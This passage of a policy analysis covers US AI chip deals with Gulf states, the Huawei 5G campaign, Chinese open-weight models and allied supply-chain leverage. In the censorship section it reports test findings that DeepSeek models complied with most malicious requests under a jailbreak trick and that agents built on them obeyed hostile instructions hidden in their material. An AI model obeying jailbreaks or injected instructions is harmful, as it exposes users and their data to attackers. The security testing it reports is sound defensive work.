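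Qatar has to control who can enter the buildings and who can use the chips remotely, and operators have to check their customers' identities. The department says its earlier deals in the region had similar requirements, and it will monitor compliance. Its announcement mentions no human rights terms or limits on surveillance, although the full agreement may include them.

The earlier deals were with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Freedom House rates all three countries "Not Free".

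G42, an AI company in the wealthy United Arab Emirates, is the best example of an American offer displacing a Chinese one. It had relied on Huawei equipment, but because the United States led in chips and models, it agreed to remove that equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Microsoft said the two companies had also signed a binding agreement on secure and responsible AI, backed by the U.S. and UAE governments.

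There is much less reason to think it changed how the Emirates treat their residents. In 2019 the New York Times reported that Emirati intelligence was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track users' conversations and movements. Reporters traced the app to companies connected with G42. ToTok's makers denied spying. Nothing in the published terms of the later chip deals would stop an Emirati agency from using its new, better computers to do what the newspaper described.

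An American company that runs a data centre can refuse a customer or report misuse, if it wants to and its contract allows it. But Qatar's QAI will run its own 100,000 chips, and it could use them for an American model, an Arabic one or a Chinese open-weight one. The identity checks will show whether a Chinese company is renting the chips, but not whether the Qatari government is using them to read its residents' messages.

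These deals are still defensible, because Gulf governments have the money to buy advanced computing from somebody, and a deal with security conditions is better for the United States and its allies than a Chinese deal without them. But this argument is about keeping chips from Beijing, and it holds whether or not the buyer governs decently.

### The campaign against Chinese 5G equipment

The United States has tried before to keep a Chinese product out of other countries' infrastructure. Around 2018, American diplomats began urging governments to exclude Huawei from 5G mobile networks, and in 2020 the State Department expanded the effort into its Clean Network initiative. GPPi calls the results mixed.

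Australia barred Huawei in August 2018, but heavy American lobbying failed to persuade Britain to do the same. In January 2020 British ministers decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. They changed course after Washington cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology in May. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment with unfamiliar replacement chips. In July ministers banned new purchases from the end of the year and told operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

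Elsewhere the campaign was slower or failed. Germany did not agree until 2024 to remove Chinese components from the core of its 5G networks, and gave operators until the end of 2026. The Emirates kept Huawei even though this helped hold up their purchase of American F-35 fighter jets. Huawei still has about 30 percent of the world market for telecoms equipment, according to the research firm Dell'Oro, much of it from sales in China.

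The United States has an advantage in AI that it lacked in 5G, which is that it has the best product. No American company made complete 5G networks, so Washington was asking countries to pay more for Swedish, Finnish or South Korean equipment. But Chinese models are harder to restrict than 5G equipment, because governments license mobile operators and can order them to take down an antenna, while nobody needs a licence to download a model. An allied government could ban Chinese models from its own offices and still have little idea what its universities and start-ups were using.

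Switching suppliers also did not guarantee that the customer would behave better. In 2022 the New York Times reported, from leaked documents, that Nokia had for years helped connect Russia's largest mobile network to SORM, the system that the security services use to intercept calls and messages. Nokia is based in Finland, a democracy, and the US government was recommending its networks to other countries. The company said it was required to make its products compatible with SORM and did not make or run the system itself.

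### What China offers

The Chinese offer is much simpler. A ministry can get an open-weight model for free, adapt it to the local language and keep using it regardless of what Beijing or Washington decides. After the June shutdown, being able to keep the model has some value even to governments that distrust China.

Good evidence shows that people use these models, although the best figures are about a year old. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8 percent. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one program can download the same model thousands of times and a bank that uses a model every day may have downloaded it once.

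Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the AI chatbot market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, and that its use in Africa was two to four times the level in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and estimated these shares from its own data, but the pattern is plausible. The highest shares are in countries where American companies restrict or do not sell their services, while price probably mattered more in Africa, so users in neither case rejected American products because they preferred Chinese values.

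Close partners of the United States also use Chinese models. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-backed programme that builds models for South-East Asian languages, released a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. It had previously built on open models from Meta and Google.

A free model still needs chips, and the best chips are American. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would run a national AI system on Huawei's chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Malaysia is now one of the five countries that need a licence for American chips, which gives it more reason to consider Huawei again.

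China has also offered other governments membership of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Li said AI should not become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and aimed the proposal at developing countries that have no part in writing Western rules on AI. The American export programme treats these countries as customers and offers them nothing equivalent. GPPi counts the organisation's launch among the reasons why the American programme is likely to matter more. It is too early to tell whether the organisation's members will influence anything that Beijing cares about.

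### Censorship and security in Chinese models

The free models have security and accuracy problems. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Chinese Communist Party's false or misleading claims as the American models did. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working on, so a bank would take a serious risk by letting one read its email.

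CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, and Chinese developers have since replaced the models it tested. CrowdStrike, a private security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests, and 27 percent when the request mentioned that the program was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think the developers had planned this, and suggested that training the model to avoid certain subjects might also have affected the code it writes.

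Users can correct some of the problems with Chinese open models. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and published the result. Users can also keep their data on their own systems by running the model themselves, whereas DeepSeek's own app sends conversations to servers in China. A deliberately hidden weakness would be much harder to find, because nobody can yet rule one out by inspecting a model's parameters.

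These faults mostly affect what citizens can learn about China and how safe their data is, and have little to do with whether a government jails its critics.

### Beijing's own export controls

China may not keep releasing its best models openly. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licences for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the ministry issues the final list, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

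A country that has downloaded a Chinese model can therefore keep it, but has no guarantee of getting the next one. If Beijing held back new releases, a ministry could keep using its current model, but models age quickly and it would be a year out of date by the following year. This would hurt the ministry much more slowly than Washington cutting off access to a hosted model, and would give it time to find a replacement.

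### Pax Silica

The United States also asks its allies and partners to join it as suppliers. Pax Silica, which the State Department started in December 2025, brings together countries that provide the minerals, chips, energy and factories that AI depends on. Germany and the EU signed on in June 2026.

On 15 November ten governments signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technology and infrastructure that need protection. The technology includes materials and manufacturing know-how that a hostile buyer could use for military or economic advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, power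 grids and data networks.

They also called for stronger enforcement of their own laws against hostile access to these assets, and proposed working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and AI security. The declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the declaration does not name China or specify how governments will carry it out. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish that the department had spent any of the money.

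The signatories stressed that members should have "mutually beneficial access" to new technology, but reports of the text mention no promise to supply chips or models. Singapore's experience suggests that the phrase has had little practical effect so far. Singapore signed on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department filed the rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going there.

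Pax Silica includes Qatar and the Emirates, so it is not the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed, and it does not ask members about repression at home. Chinese state media object to it for other reasons. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation. Beijing has an interest in making this criticism, and its own draft controls would also split the market, but the article is right that separate supply chains cost more.

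### The leverage allies hold

The United States depends on allies for parts of the chip supply chain that it could not replace for years. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines need mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply most of the specialised chemicals. If any of these countries stopped exporting, American laboratories would eventually run short of computing power.

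This leverage is hard to use in practice. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source from California, so Washington could retaliate against the same machines. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. The effects would also take time. A factory that already has its machines can run for months without new ones, though it would need ASML's engineers and spare parts sooner. Washington's June order, by contrast, took effect within hours.

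Allies have more power to bargain over future cooperation. When Washington tightened its controls on chipmaking in 2022, it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own companies' sales to China, and both did so the following year. They could have asked for something in return, such as guaranteed notice before any cut-off of American models. They still can, because Washington needs them each time it wants to tighten the rules.

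Acting together would strengthen their position. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, which are among the governments that matter most here, were not among the ten that signed in San Francisco. The State Department described the meeting as a founders' retreat, so their absence may not mean that they refused. Still, a group that includes Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based, cannot negotiate for the whole supply chain.

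### Whether to accept dependence

According to GPPi, European governments can either support suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese, which costs more and for now means weaker models, or buy the best technology and accept that its owner may use it against them. GPPi doubts that Europe can escape all its dependencies, and advises governments to decide which ones they most need to reduce. It also sees an opportunity for companies such as Nokia, Siemens and SAP to reach new markets by joining American packages.

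Besides the June shutdown, Europeans who want independence can point to a 2025 Associated Press report that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off its services to the court, which later decided to move to German office software. GPPi expects any American administration to use access to advanced AI to both reward and pressure other countries while American laboratories are ahead. An administration could, for example, offer restricted models only to countries that also buy American chips and cloud services.

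Europe has started to fund alternatives. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for very large AI data centres, and ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so these sums will not be enough for Europe to match the most advanced models, but they may keep a competent European model available.

The case for accepting dependence is that the better product is usually worth the risk. Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to a hospital system, a free open model provides three-quarters of that value, and keeping the open model ready as a backup costs 5 a year.

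| What the hospitals use | No shutdown | 18-day shutdown | 180-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model only | 100 | 95 | 51 |
| American model with an open backup | 95 | 94 | 83 |
| Open model only | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Even with a shutdown like June's every year, the hospitals do much better with the American model than without it. The open model would be the better choice only if they lost the American one for more than 91 days a year. On these figures, a government that refuses American AI on principle gives up a quarter of the benefit to avoid a fairly small expected loss.

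The table leaves out the two strongest reasons for caution. Some days matter far more than others, and a hospital that loses its cyber defences during an attack could lose more than it gained all year. A dependent government can also give way in a trade dispute because it fears a shutdown, even if none happens. Washington can threaten to take away the full 100 if the hospitals have no backup, but only 25 if they can switch to an open model within hours.

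For most uses, a backup gives an ally most of the protection of full independence at a small fraction of the cost. But intelligence services and power grid operators may need a domestic system that they use every day, because staff who have never worked with a backup will not trust it in an emergency.

The best open model available as a backup is Chinese, and by Raschka's measure it is nearly three months ahead of the best American one. An ally that wants to rely less on Washington has to use a model whose developers answer to Beijing, accept an older American one, or pay to keep Mistral or a similar company competitive. American companies could make the choice easier by publishing stronger open models, which the administration encouraged in its 2025 action plan. Allies would then have a backup without Chinese censorship, but Washington would have less leverage over them.
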